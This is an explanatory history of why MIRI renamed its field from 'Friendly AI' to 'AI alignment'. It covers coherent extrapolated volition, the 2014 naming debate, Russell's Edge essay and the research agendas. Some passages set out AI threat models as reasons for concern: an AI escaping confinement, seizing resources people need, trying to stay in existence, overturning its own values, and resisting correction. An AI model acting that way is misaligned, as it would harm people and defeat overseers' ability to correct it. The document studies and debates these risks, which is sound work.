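# Why MIRI renamed its field from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

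## What did "Friendly AI" mean before 2014?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on how to make sure artificial intelligence does good rather than enormous harm once it surpasses human ability. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky named this subject "Friendly AI", and MIRI used the name until late 2014. It then began writing about "aligned" AI, and "AI alignment" has since become the usual name for the field. By late 2014, "Friendly AI" had been in use for more than a decade, and people meant several different things by it.

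The worry behind both names concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, and the far more capable "superintelligence" that might follow it. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, summarized the case for this worry. They argued that an AI as good as its makers at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at making the next improvement, so it might quickly surpass human ability. Nothing in this process would make the AI benevolent. Almost any goal, even calculating the digits of pi, is easier to reach with more resources, including those people need to live. Confining the AI would require people to outwit something smarter than they are, and at best it would delay the danger until a less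 careful team built another.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky recalled making "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen, when he thought he needed only to create a powerful self-improving process and let it run. By his account, he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, his age when he co-founded the institute.

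### The 2001 definition

In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length account of the subject. It defined Friendly AI by what an AI does, as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term was "not intended to imply a particular internal solution", such as copying the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI could somehow get stably Friendly behaviour by always picking the first option in alphabetical order, that would be "an excellent and entirely acceptable decision system". He thought even "behaviour" slightly overstated the matter, since people really care about the results.

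Yudkowsky also restricted how an AI could meet this definition. He ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such solutions to fail in the long term, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain the AI. He also believed that, as far as anyone knew, a mind could act coherently only by modelling the world and predicting the results of its actions, so a designer had to care about its inner workings as well. The book's subtitle is "The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures", and most of the book is about an AI's goals, even though the definition was based on its results. A reader could easily conclude that "Friendly AI" just meant an AI with good goals.

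Even so, the book was mainly about how to design a goal system, not which goals to put in it. Yudkowsky divided the work into "content" (getting the AI to make a given decision correctly), "acquisition" (enabling it to learn what Friendliness is) and "structure" (getting it to want to learn). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He was certain that programmers would make mistakes, so he thought the AI had to want to find and correct them. Without acquisition and structure, he wrote, theorising about content was "great fun but it is worse than useless". He still needed some content to work with, so he assumed that the AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil people's requests. A later wiki summary, the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, also describes the book as a work about goal system design.

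### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later Yudkowsky did address content, with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. He introduced it with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

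With the boxes, correcting one fact is enough. Yudkowsky then supposed that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and that the question is what a Friendly AI's code should look like. To answer for Fred, somebody would have to work out what he would say after years of learning and reflection, during which he might also become a rather different person. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work this out using detailed knowledge of Fred's mind, and to do it for all of humanity together.

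The result would be what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also proposed that it should take less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring about a particular one. In the same essay, he said that he had decided two days later that rules of this sort did not belong in the starting procedure.

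Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a procedure to run first. It would find out what humanity would want and then give way to that, whether it was another AI, a constitution or no AI at all. He chose this indirect approach because he trusted nobody, himself included, to write down moral rules for all time. People in 1800 would have been horrified by much of life in 2000, and he expected today's morals to look as bad to later generations. He also discussed a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI took effect and answer only yes or no, though he was unsure whether a sound theory would need one.

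CEV is memorable and fun to argue about, which Yudkowsky thought was a danger. He thought a project would have to solve three problems: keeping an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and specifying a goal that would not accidentally wipe out the human species. He called the third "the hard part". For example, an AI that programmers had trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. CEV addressed the second problem, which he considered only moderately difficult, yet he complained that "all attention tends to focus on that which is easiest to argue about".

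The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* said that a friendly AI would need CEV from the beginning. Muehlhauser and Bostrom used "Friendly AI" for a machine with human, or at least humane, values in its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. A Singularity Institute paper defined the term by "benevolent motivations" that stay stable as the AI improves itself. In 2013, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* applied the term to agents that "reliably implement human values". It also quoted the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which described friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans".

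Yudkowsky was partly responsible for this. In June 2004 he told SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technology, that setting a working Friendly AI in motion was the same act as manifesting an approximation of humankind's collective volition. But defining Friendly AI by its motives is different from the 2001 definition. A well-meaning AI can do terrible harm because it is wrong about the world, and the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* lists that case as a "failure of Friendliness".

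### A field, a product and a design

By 2012 people close to the institute were complaining that they could not tell what "Friendly AI" covered. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (ChrisHallquist, 2012) was posted on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. To "taboo" a word there is to stop using it and say what one means. ChrisHallquist cited a paper by Muehlhauser and a colleague that seemed to treat "Oracle AI" (a system that only answers questions) and "Nanny AI" (one that watches over humanity and holds back more dangerous technology) as alternatives to Friendly AI, even though either might fit the institute's official definition. Muehlhauser replied that building a Nanny AI might require solving every problem that Friendly AI involves, in which case it was Friendly AI. ChrisHallquist objected that being able to build one thing does not make it the same as the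 other.

"Friendly AI" in its broadest sense was the name of a field of study. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* calls it "an umbrella term for multiple design methodologies", so someone with a rival design was still working on Friendly AI in this sense.

"Friendly AI" also meant the machine that the field was supposed to produce. In the LessWrong thread, Kaj Sotala, a commenter who had collected dated examples, quoted a chapter by Yudkowsky in which the term could also mean "an AI created with specified motivations". The 2001 glossary had already distinguished an AI designed to be Friendly, which could fail to be so despite careful design, from an AI that is currently Friendly.

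Other people took "Friendly AI" to be Yudkowsky's own theory. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI system himself, called it "one particular approach to instilling AGI's with morality" (Goertzel 2002). In his summary, the AI has one top-level goal, to be good to humans, and pursues everything else, including its own survival, as a means to that goal. People teach it what the goal involves and keep it away from the outside world until it understands. Because its goal is to be Friendly, it will change its own code only in ways that keep it Friendly.

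Goertzel did not believe the last step. He thought that minds naturally settle into a structure with their most abstract values at the top, and that kindness to one species was too concrete to stay there. He expected an AI built this way to eventually overturn its own values while rewriting itself. He admitted that his model of the mind was only a hypothesis. The institute made him its director of research in 2007 despite this disagreement.

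Academic writers often read the term as Goertzel had. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, treated "friendly AI" as the Singularity Institute's proposal, called its analysis insufficient and offered another. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for AGI*, listed it among many proposals, including roboethics, artificial morals and robot rights. These writers could hardly use "Friendly AI" as a neutral name for the field, since someone could reject the proposal and still want advanced AI to be safe.

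### A plan to build one

The institute originally set out to build Friendly AI, not only to study it. From 2000 to 2006 its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines, which takes the wording from tax filings. In 2007 the mission became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to foster a community to research "Safe and Friendly" AI. The 2010 version mentioned the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. It omitted the word "Friendly", four years before MIRI stopped using the word in its research.

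The institute took its present name in January 2013, after selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and moving its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation. MIRI (2013) announced that it would now do only research, with "Friendly AI math research" as the priority, and described a Friendly AI as a stably self-improving AI "with humane values". It separated mathematical problems, such as a logical difficulty for systems that can modify themselves, from philosophical ones that nobody could yet state clearly, such as how to extrapolate human values, the central idea of CEV. MIRI chose the mathematics partly because well-defined problems could interest mathematicians who did not share its worries. It was therefore putting most of its effort into problems other than CEV, which many readers equated with Friendly AI.

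MIRI changed its mission again that year, to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It would do this through research, raising awareness and giving advice, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, which Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI in 2013, explains that "as necessary" was a compromise. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser preferred to talk about humanity creating it and hoped that MIRI would never have to try, though he would not rule it out.

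Yudkowsky gave his side of this at a strategy meeting in October 2013. Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also took part (MIRI 2014), as did Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own Friendly AI or on producing results for everyone to use. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing a stack of results to some random AGI project thirty years later. He said the work had to happen in a project that had taken the danger seriously from the ground up, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement".

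Amodei tested this by asking whether a general vision system built by Google could go into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's answer was mostly yes, provided that the system only informed the AI's beliefs and did not decide its actions. He doubted that anyone could take a finished AI built without such care and add Friendliness afterward. He therefore used "Friendly AI" to mean a particular kind of machine that somebody would have to design as such from the start. In April 2014, MIRI (2014) put the number of researchers working full time on Friendly AI at "perhaps fewer than five worldwide".

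In a 2025 post on the race to build Friendly AI, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, argued that MIRI had aimed around 2013 to build a "world-altering" Friendly AI. Dai called this a bad plan even by what people knew at the time, because a small team would run into safety problems it could not see. One reader replied that they had associated the plan with the years around 2004. The 2013 documents support Dai's date. Yudkowsky still wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI from scratch, and MIRI's bylaws acknowledged that MIRI might have to do it. It is much less clear from the documents that MIRI as a whole expected to build one, since its executive director hoped it would not.

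## Why did MIRI want another name?

In June 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked LessWrong readers what to call the subject MIRI studied. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he granted that "Friendly AI" was the most established term and had some advantages. But he wrote that it might make people think MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program". Two years earlier ChrisHallquist had complained that nobody could tell what the term covered, but Muehlhauser was more worried about what strangers would think of MIRI when they heard it.

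He had copied the post from his personal blog, so it was not an announcement by MIRI. Nor had he been avoiding the term himself, as the article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom with "Friendly AI" in its title was on Cambridge University Press's journals site by April 2014. The idea of changing the name was not new. One commenter found a 2009 thread from the institute's mailing list in which people had suggested "safely scalable AI", "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "moral AI". People on LessWrong had also worried about sounding respectable. In *against "AI risk"*, a discussion from April 2012, one participant thought that "posthumanity" might be an accurate label for what concerned them but sounded "a lot less respectable than 'AI'".

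### The candidates

Muehlhauser went through five replacements, counting "safe AGI" and "AGI safety" as one, and found something wrong with each.

| Candidate | Its appeal | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI, AGI safety | Easier to understand than "Friendly AI". People like being safe, and governments like saying that they pay for safety. | AI researchers might answer that nobody could make such a powerful system safe, so the research is a pipe dream. |
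| High-assurance AGI | Computer scientists already use "high assurance" for systems that they build from the ground up with unusually strong guarantees, such as autopilots. | Nobody would believe that an AGI could come with guarantees like those for a train control system. |
| AGI control, superintelligence control | It makes people think of containment, which most of them find more believable than an unconstrained AGI that is somehow safe. | People might accuse MIRI of wanting to enslave conscious machines. |
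| Ethical AGI | He mentioned none. | It sounds like philosophy, which many people consider unproductive. It seems to assume that there are objective moral truths, and that most of the work is in choosing the AI's goals. |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical AGI". | It sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics. |

Most of these objections are about a listener's first reaction, and Muehlhauser would accept some inaccuracy to improve it. For example, he thought containment probably wasn't an ultimate solution, but he did not mind if people who liked the term "AGI control" only learned that later. One of his objections to "ethical AGI" was instead about the work itself, because he did not think choosing the goals was most of it. Yudkowsky had complained ten years earlier that everyone wanted to argue about that part.

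A friend had warned Muehlhauser that AI researchers might take "AGI safety" as an accusation that their own work was unsafe. He had never heard anyone react that way, and he pointed out that researchers already wrote about topics like "safe reinforcement learning" without offending their colleagues. He ended by calling "AGI safety" his "least-disliked term these days" and wishing he knew of better options. Neither he nor anyone in the comments considered "alignment", although the commenters suggested more than a dozen other names, including "Human Compatible AGI", "Benign AGI" and, as a joke, "Human Extinction-free AI".

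### The earlier argument about "control"

Wei Dai had already raised a more serious objection to "control" than the one about slavery. In 2013 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked on mathematics with MIRI, started writing about "AI control problems", and another LessWrong contributor picked up the phrase. Dai objected that control is not the same as safety or friendliness. Most people aren't very altruistic or rational, he argued, so a person with perfect control over an AI could still be extremely dangerous.

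Dai also disliked the association with engineering, where a "control problem" is something like keeping an aircraft steady. People who heard the phrase might expect to solve the problem gradually by improving the mechanisms they had used on the first AIs. They might also overestimate how much extra money and staff would help. Dai thought most of the difficulty was in philosophy, where money and staff would help less.

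The contributor replied that Nick Bostrom was using "control problem" in his forthcoming book, and that the term usefully separated the problems AI creates from the older problem that humanity doesn't know what it wants its society to become. The contributor also found faults in the alternatives. "Friendliness just sounds silly", this person wrote, and a developer could make an AI safe merely by limiting its abilities, which would mean giving up the benefits. Another commenter doubted that the two problems would stay separate, because not knowing what we want is fairly tolerable only until a new technology threatens to lock in one vision of the future.

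Most of the rest of the exchange was about how to solve the problem. The defender of "control" thought that people could give restrained, moderately capable AIs small tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer could check, and combine the results into real progress on safety. Dai expected such AIs to be better at making AI more capable than at the philosophy that safety required. "Control" was a misleading name if Dai was right and a fairly good one if not, so they could hardly agree on the word while they disagreed about this. Dai's point about who holds the controls is stronger because it applies whichever of them was right. But Dai had no popular replacement. Muehlhauser had already turned down "optimal AI", and Dai's other ideas were "human-optimal AI", "normative AI" and "AI normativity".

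### Talking to governments

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, welcomed Muehlhauser's post. Ord called "Friendly AI" "something of an albatross around our necks" and wrote that people who take themselves seriously could not take it seriously. When he talked to parts of the UK government about the risks of AGI, he felt he could never use the term without badly undermining his own points. As far as he recalled, nobody had chosen it to appeal to policymakers or academics. He wanted MIRI and his own institute to promote a different name.

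Ord's comment is some of the best evidence in the thread because he was talking to officials, but it shows his judgement rather than theirs, since he had avoided using the term with them. Later events fit his view. When the UK published its National AI Strategy in 2021, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of a similar centre at Cambridge, welcomed its commitments on "AI safety research". The strategy also mentioned the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI. British officials were evidently comfortable with both words by then, though nobody knows how they would have responded to "Friendly AI".

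### Yudkowsky's case against "safe"

Yudkowsky argued at length against "safe AI", partly because he thought the name misrepresented the work. People would imagine that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason and that MIRI wanted to add a part to stop them doing harm, such as a conscience module or Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. Yudkowsky believed that the vast majority of self-improving AIs would be indifferent to people, so they would not be good machines that only lacked a safety part. If an AI cares only about making paperclips, patching a few dangerous behaviours does not make it harmless to humans. Developers would have to build a different machine from the ground up, with goals very close to an idealised version of our own.

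The other comments suggest he was right to expect misunderstandings, although most were different from the ones he described. One commenter objected that "safe AGI" seemed to include AIs that were unfriendly but too stupid to be dangerous. Somebody answered that the average person would not think of this, because "AGI" already suggests something very intelligent. A further reply said that "AGI safety" sounds like research on stopping an AGI from becoming powerful enough to do damage, whether or not it is friendly. Another commenter said that "safe" usually means changing the status quo as little as possible, while the point of a Friendly AI was to achieve far more than humans could. The commenters were LessWrong readers, who knew MIRI's ideas unusually well, so people unfamiliar with those ideas would presumably have found "safety" at least as ambiguous.

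Yudkowsky also thought that "safe" would put off MIRI's own supporters, most of whom were enthusiastic about technology. He asked readers to imagine somebody campaigning for "safe nuclear power plants, instead of the nuclear plants we have now". People who favour nuclear power would hear this as a claim that existing plants are unsafe, and would expect the campaigner to keep demanding more until there were no plants left. He thought MIRI's supporters had seen the same thing happen with genetically modified food and drug regulation, and would therefore expect MIRI to demand unlimited spending on tiny risks, an argument he had repeatedly rejected. This part of his case is weaker because he predicted the reaction without giving an example of anyone responding to "AI safety" in this way.

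Yudkowsky wanted a name with hardly any associations. He wrote that "Friendly AI" was there "to just not sound like anything, more or less", and that a more technical replacement should perhaps do the same. He suggested going back to Greek or Latin roots. One commenter offered "Certus-AI", from a Latin word they translated as "dependable", and another pointed out that this was close to "certifiable". If no such name could be found, Yudkowsky preferred "high-assurance AI", which at least made people think of designing a system from scratch to support certain guarantees.

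"Friendly AI" arguably did sound like something, because "friendly" is an ordinary English word. As early as 2001, Yudkowsky had to explain that he did not mean the human instinct for friendship. One commenter had found that people took the term to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders. Another thought that it now sounded like a companion robot, and might have sounded like C-3PO even when Yudkowsky chose it. The name therefore failed his own test, but the test was sensible because a word without associations is less likely to mislead people.

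*Branding*, a later forum post in favour of "AGI safety", reports that people start nodding and smiling when they hear "safety", but that on first hearing "AI alignment" "they just don't know what it means". The post also favours "safety" because the word is broad enough to include work on confining AIs or limiting their tasks, though that breadth was one of the things that bothered Yudkowsky about it.

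### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser answered that most of these objections applied to "safe AGI" and not to "AGI safety". Yudkowsky had said that he couldn't imagine Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, supporting anything called "safe computing", since everyone in that field knows that no system is perfectly safe. Muehlhauser pointed out that Schneier was happy to work in "computer security". That name only implies that people are trying to provide a reasonable level of security, and many technology enthusiasts work in the field. This is a good answer to the worry about putting off supporters.

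The name "AGI safety" does less to stop people from imagining a safety module. Muehlhauser admitted that this was more of a concern, though still a small one. He thought that once people had accepted "AGI safety" as a subject, MIRI could explain that it meant designing the whole system differently, as engineers already do for some safety-critical machines. He also conceded that even most computer scientists knew nothing about this approach. MIRI would have had to explain a lot whichever of these names it chose. Yudkowsky later set out objections to both "AI safety" and "control problem" on Arbital, an explanatory website.

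Muehlhauser disagreed mainly about whom the name should impress. He thought that MIRI's bottleneck was "attracting brilliant researchers", and that funding would be easier to find once it had them. A "whimsical home-brewed term" made them harder to attract. He had given similar reasons for moving MIRI toward technical research at an October 2013 strategy meeting, in a transcript published by Open Philanthropy. He said that technical research drew very able people more easily than strategy research did, and that it got much more "traction with academia". He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to think about the problem. Jacob Steinhardt called this oversimplified, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the best ones for the job.

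Muehlhauser did not name any researcher whom "Friendly AI" had put off, but he cited a poll in the comments in which another name was ahead. He expected LessWrong readers to be more sympathetic to the old name than anyone, so he argued that if even they preferred something else, outsiders surely would too. But one commenter pointed out that the voters had just been reading about how outsiders react to each term, and had probably picked the one they thought would be most effective. Muehlhauser also said that MIRI put academics off with its "shockingly-arrogant-for-academia" tone and by seeming not to know what other researchers had already done. A new name would not fix either problem. The old name plausibly did some harm, but these comments don't show how much. Changing it was easy compared with fixing MIRI's other problems, so even a small benefit might have been worth having.

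### Was academic machine learning the audience?

The participants in the 2014 thread wanted a name that would lead capable people who had never heard of MIRI to take the subject seriously, whatever their field. Muehlhauser considered how AI researchers would respond to each candidate, and he cared about MIRI's reputation in academia, but nobody singled out machine learning. He and Ord also wanted to reach policymakers, and Muehlhauser described the people he wanted to recruit only as "brilliant researchers". One commenter liked "AGI" because it sounded technical and would probably help to recruit mathematicians, whom MIRI was already trying to attract.

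Two of the best-known academics in AI had also been willing to use the old name. In the first chapter of the 2009 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that "guaranteeing that what we create is really Friendly AI is also a concern", and cited Yudkowsky. Near the end of the book, they spent three and a half pages on whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race. There they reported Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognising that their designs may be flawed. They added that nobody could simply give an AI a fixed set of values, because a very powerful AI with the prevailing morals of 1800 would now be fighting to bring back slavery.

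MIRI and its supporters were pleased that the textbook discussed Friendly AI. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), MIRI welcomed "such mainstream academic exposure" and noted that 1200 universities used the book. The same passages had appeared on LessWrong by April 2011, in *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, where one reader called them the biggest boost to Friendly AI's legitimacy that they could think of. Another reader suspected that Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky, because they described the challenge as one of "mechanism design" with "checks and balances", terms the reader associated with getting many separate agents to behave well and not with Yudkowsky's approach. When somebody suggested that Russell and Norvig were simplifying for students, the sceptic replied that they had already spent five pages explaining mechanism design earlier in the book.

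The textbook shows that academics were willing to use the term "Friendly AI" in print. It is weaker evidence that they would have used the name for their own work, because Russell and Norvig were mainly describing somebody else's proposal. Some researchers also had objections that a new name would not have answered. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, told Muehlhauser in 2012 that Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual and theoretical problems, and that most AGI researchers did not accept it but had not bothered to criticise it.

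## How did "alignment" become the new name?

When Luke Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers in June 2014 about replacements for "Friendly AI", nobody had suggested "alignment". That autumn, MIRI's researchers drafted a technical agenda describing the problems they meant to work on. They still used "Friendly AI" in the draft of 23 October, but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Around the time of this change, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom MIRI credits with the word, published an essay about "the value alignment problem". MIRI released the agenda on 23 December as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

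### Russell's essay

Russell was writing for Edge, a website where well-known scientists respond to one another's ideas. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had argued there in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that the fear of AI taking over was a kind of religious belief. He thought people should worry about dangerous hardware, such as cheap killer drones, whether a terrorist or an algorithm was steering it. Edge's editor invited replies of up to 500 words.

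*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) opens by recalling that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell accepted that many arguments for worrying about AI were unconvincing, particularly those based on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He worried instead about machines that are very good at making decisions, meaning decisions expected to score well by a utility function that a human designer presumably supplies. That function might not be "perfectly aligned" with human values, which are hard to pin down. He added that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it do whatever task it has.

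Russell gave a mathematical reason why leaving something out of the objective function can matter so much. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. For example, if a factory's objective covers output and cost but not pollution, the plan that scores best may pollute enormously. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

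Russell wanted AI researchers to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" instead of aiming at "pure intelligence". He did not want anyone to regulate basic research. He thought researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines, if the machines were going to work around people. He compared the problem to containment, which nuclear fusion researchers treat as an intrinsic part of their subject.

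One reader thought that MIRI could attract businesses by describing its work this way. A firm whose stock-trading program rewrites itself would want proof that the program will keep trying to make a profit, so it might be much more interested in an institute that studies how to preserve an AI's goals than in one that studies "friendliness". Another reader objected to the word "provably", because people's values are not provably aligned even with each other's.

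### Who suggested the word?

Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI employee, later recalled that Russell and MIRI were both looking for a new name in 2014 and disliked Nick Bostrom's "control problem". By his account, Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both started using it publicly. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, traced "AI alignment" to the Edge essay instead. In his version, Bensinger picked up Russell's phrase from the essay and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015.

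It is unclear whether Russell's essay came out before MIRI changed its drafts. The essay is usually dated 14 November, six days before the first draft known to use the new word, but this is probably wrong. Edge put that date on Lanier's piece, which opened the discussion, and Russell is seventeenth in a list of eighteen people who replied. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), published on 18 November, responded to several of the others but discussed Russell only in an update at the end, which reported that he "has now added a nice reply". He therefore seems to have replied on or after 18 November. People were discussing his essay by the end of the month, and CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by a Cambridge research centre that he advised, followed on 8 December.

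If that is right, MIRI's researchers had at most about two days to read the essay and change their draft. It seems more likely that they already knew the word, as Bensinger's account implies. Davidad's sequence also leaves out the December agenda, which others at MIRI wrote before the year he says Yudkowsky adopted the term. He may still be right about how the exact phrase "AI alignment" spread.

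The dates can't show whether Russell and MIRI had the conversation Bensinger describes, or which of them first used the word in it. Bensinger was writing years later, after talking briefly with Yudkowsky. He also showed his account to Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda. Soares said that "it doesn't seem to quite line up with my recollections" but that it might be better than nothing. He had only skimmed it, and he didn't say what he remembered differently. The account covers MIRI's terminology from 2001 onward, so he may not have disagreed with the part about Russell. But he was in a better position than almost anyone to know why the drafts changed, so his doubts are a good reason not to rely on the details.

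Everyone agrees that the word came from Russell, but he was not the first to apply "value alignment" to machines. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) used it for a version of the principal-agent problem, in which someone has to delegate work to an agent with different values. Here the principal is a user and the agent is a technological artifact with limited perception and abilities. The paper identifies conditions that are necessary for the user to trust such an agent, and proves that they can always be created. Davidad, who pointed out the paper, found that it had only 18 citations and thought Russell might or might not have got the phrase from it. The similarity is weak evidence either way, since "alignment" is an ordinary word for getting two parties to work toward the same goal.

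### The December agenda

MIRI changed its vocabulary gradually. In its response to the Edge discussion, it called the subject "AGI safety", the name Muehlhauser had disliked least in June. On 13 December it still used "Friendly AI" in *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, which asked LessWrong readers to help name a new website for technical discussion. None of the seven proposed names included "alignment".

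The same announcement explained why MIRI would not put "friendly" or "normative" in the forum's name. Such words might suggest that MIRI thought of AI in human terms, or that its staff were "AI-hating technophobes" or moral philosophers. When a reader asked what was wrong with moral philosophy, the announcement's author replied that it was a perfectly good field, but that newcomers tended to overestimate how central it was to the work. Most people associated with MIRI did not think the main difficulty was listing the right moral principles. Yudkowsky, for example, thought the hard part was keeping an AI stable while it modified itself. Another commenter answered that if MIRI didn't consider moral philosophy central, it was probably doing the work wrong.

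Ten days later MIRI released the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They thought that building one involved three challenges:

- making an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it
- formally specifying beneficial goals
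- making sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve its design, since they will inevitably make mistakes in the first version.

Only the challenge of specifying goals is about what the AI should value. The challenge of reliability, or building an agent that is "alignable in the first place", was where Soares and Fallenstein found the most problems they could work on. One was how an agent should reason about a physical world that it is part of. Another was decision theory, the study of what makes one available action better than another. MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, listed six supporting papers, only one of which was about value learning, or how to get an AI to learn what people value.

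This is the best evidence from the time for an explanation that people at MIRI gave later. One of them recalled that "Friendly AI research" had always meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe, but that the word "Friendly" made it sound like only the problem of giving an AI good values. MIRI therefore wanted a more neutral word that implied less. In the June discussion, Yudkowsky had similarly asked for a name that sounded like hardly anything. The explanation is a recollection, but it fits both the agenda and MIRI's reasons for keeping "friendly" out of the forum's name.

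The new definition was still partly about an AI's goals, whereas Yudkowsky's 2001 definition depended only on what an AI did. An AI that behaved well without pursuing any beneficial goal could therefore be Friendly, but would not obviously count as "aligned" under the agenda's definition. Soares and Fallenstein also required the AI to pursue its goals "reliably", so having beneficial goals was not enough. They wanted a theoretical understanding of why the system would work, because a system that only seemed to meet the three challenges might fail in situations its programmers had never imagined.

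They left open whose interests "human interests" meant and how to combine the interests of people who disagree. In a footnote to a revised version, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, they suggested that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, because they did not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

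The title of the December agenda did not include Russell's word "value", but Yudkowsky used it the following year in his reference pages on Arbital. He created the overview page in March 2015 and at first called the field "value alignment theory". He later added "AI alignment theory" as another name, and eventually made "AI alignment" the main one. By its last update in January 2017, *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) used "value alignment problem", a phrase he credited Russell with coining, only for what he called the "primary subproblem" of aligning an AI's preferences with human ones, possibly in an idealised form.

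Yudkowsky hardly changed the definition as he changed the name. In the early versions, he defined value alignment theory as the study of how to develop a highly advanced AI so that running it "produces good real-world outcomes". That covers much more than an AI's values, so the name "value alignment theory" was too narrow.

Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* defined the AI alignment problem as how to create AIs such that running them has good results. This included the value alignment problem of how to create AIs that *want* to bring about good results, which in turn included value learning. An AI might have slightly wrong goals but let its programmers switch it off and correct its goals. Its values would not be aligned, but designing it to accept correction is clearly part of getting good results. People who thought of the whole field as value alignment might easily neglect that work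 or assume that somebody else was doing it.

Arbital did not rename all of its other pages. *The tree of AI alignment on Arbital*, a later index of the site, still includes a page called "Researchers in value alignment theory". MIRI also went back to "value" for a while. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda called "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems", and it was still using that name in a note of 15 July. When it released the agenda on 27 July, the title was "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the release, does not explain why MIRI dropped "value", so we have to look for the reason on Arbital. The reason was not a change in the work, because the agenda had the same eight research problems in May and July, apart from some rewording.

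### Rockets and bridges

On the same overview page, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted "alignment" to suggest that people who build an AI have to point it in a particular direction, as they would a rocket. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it.

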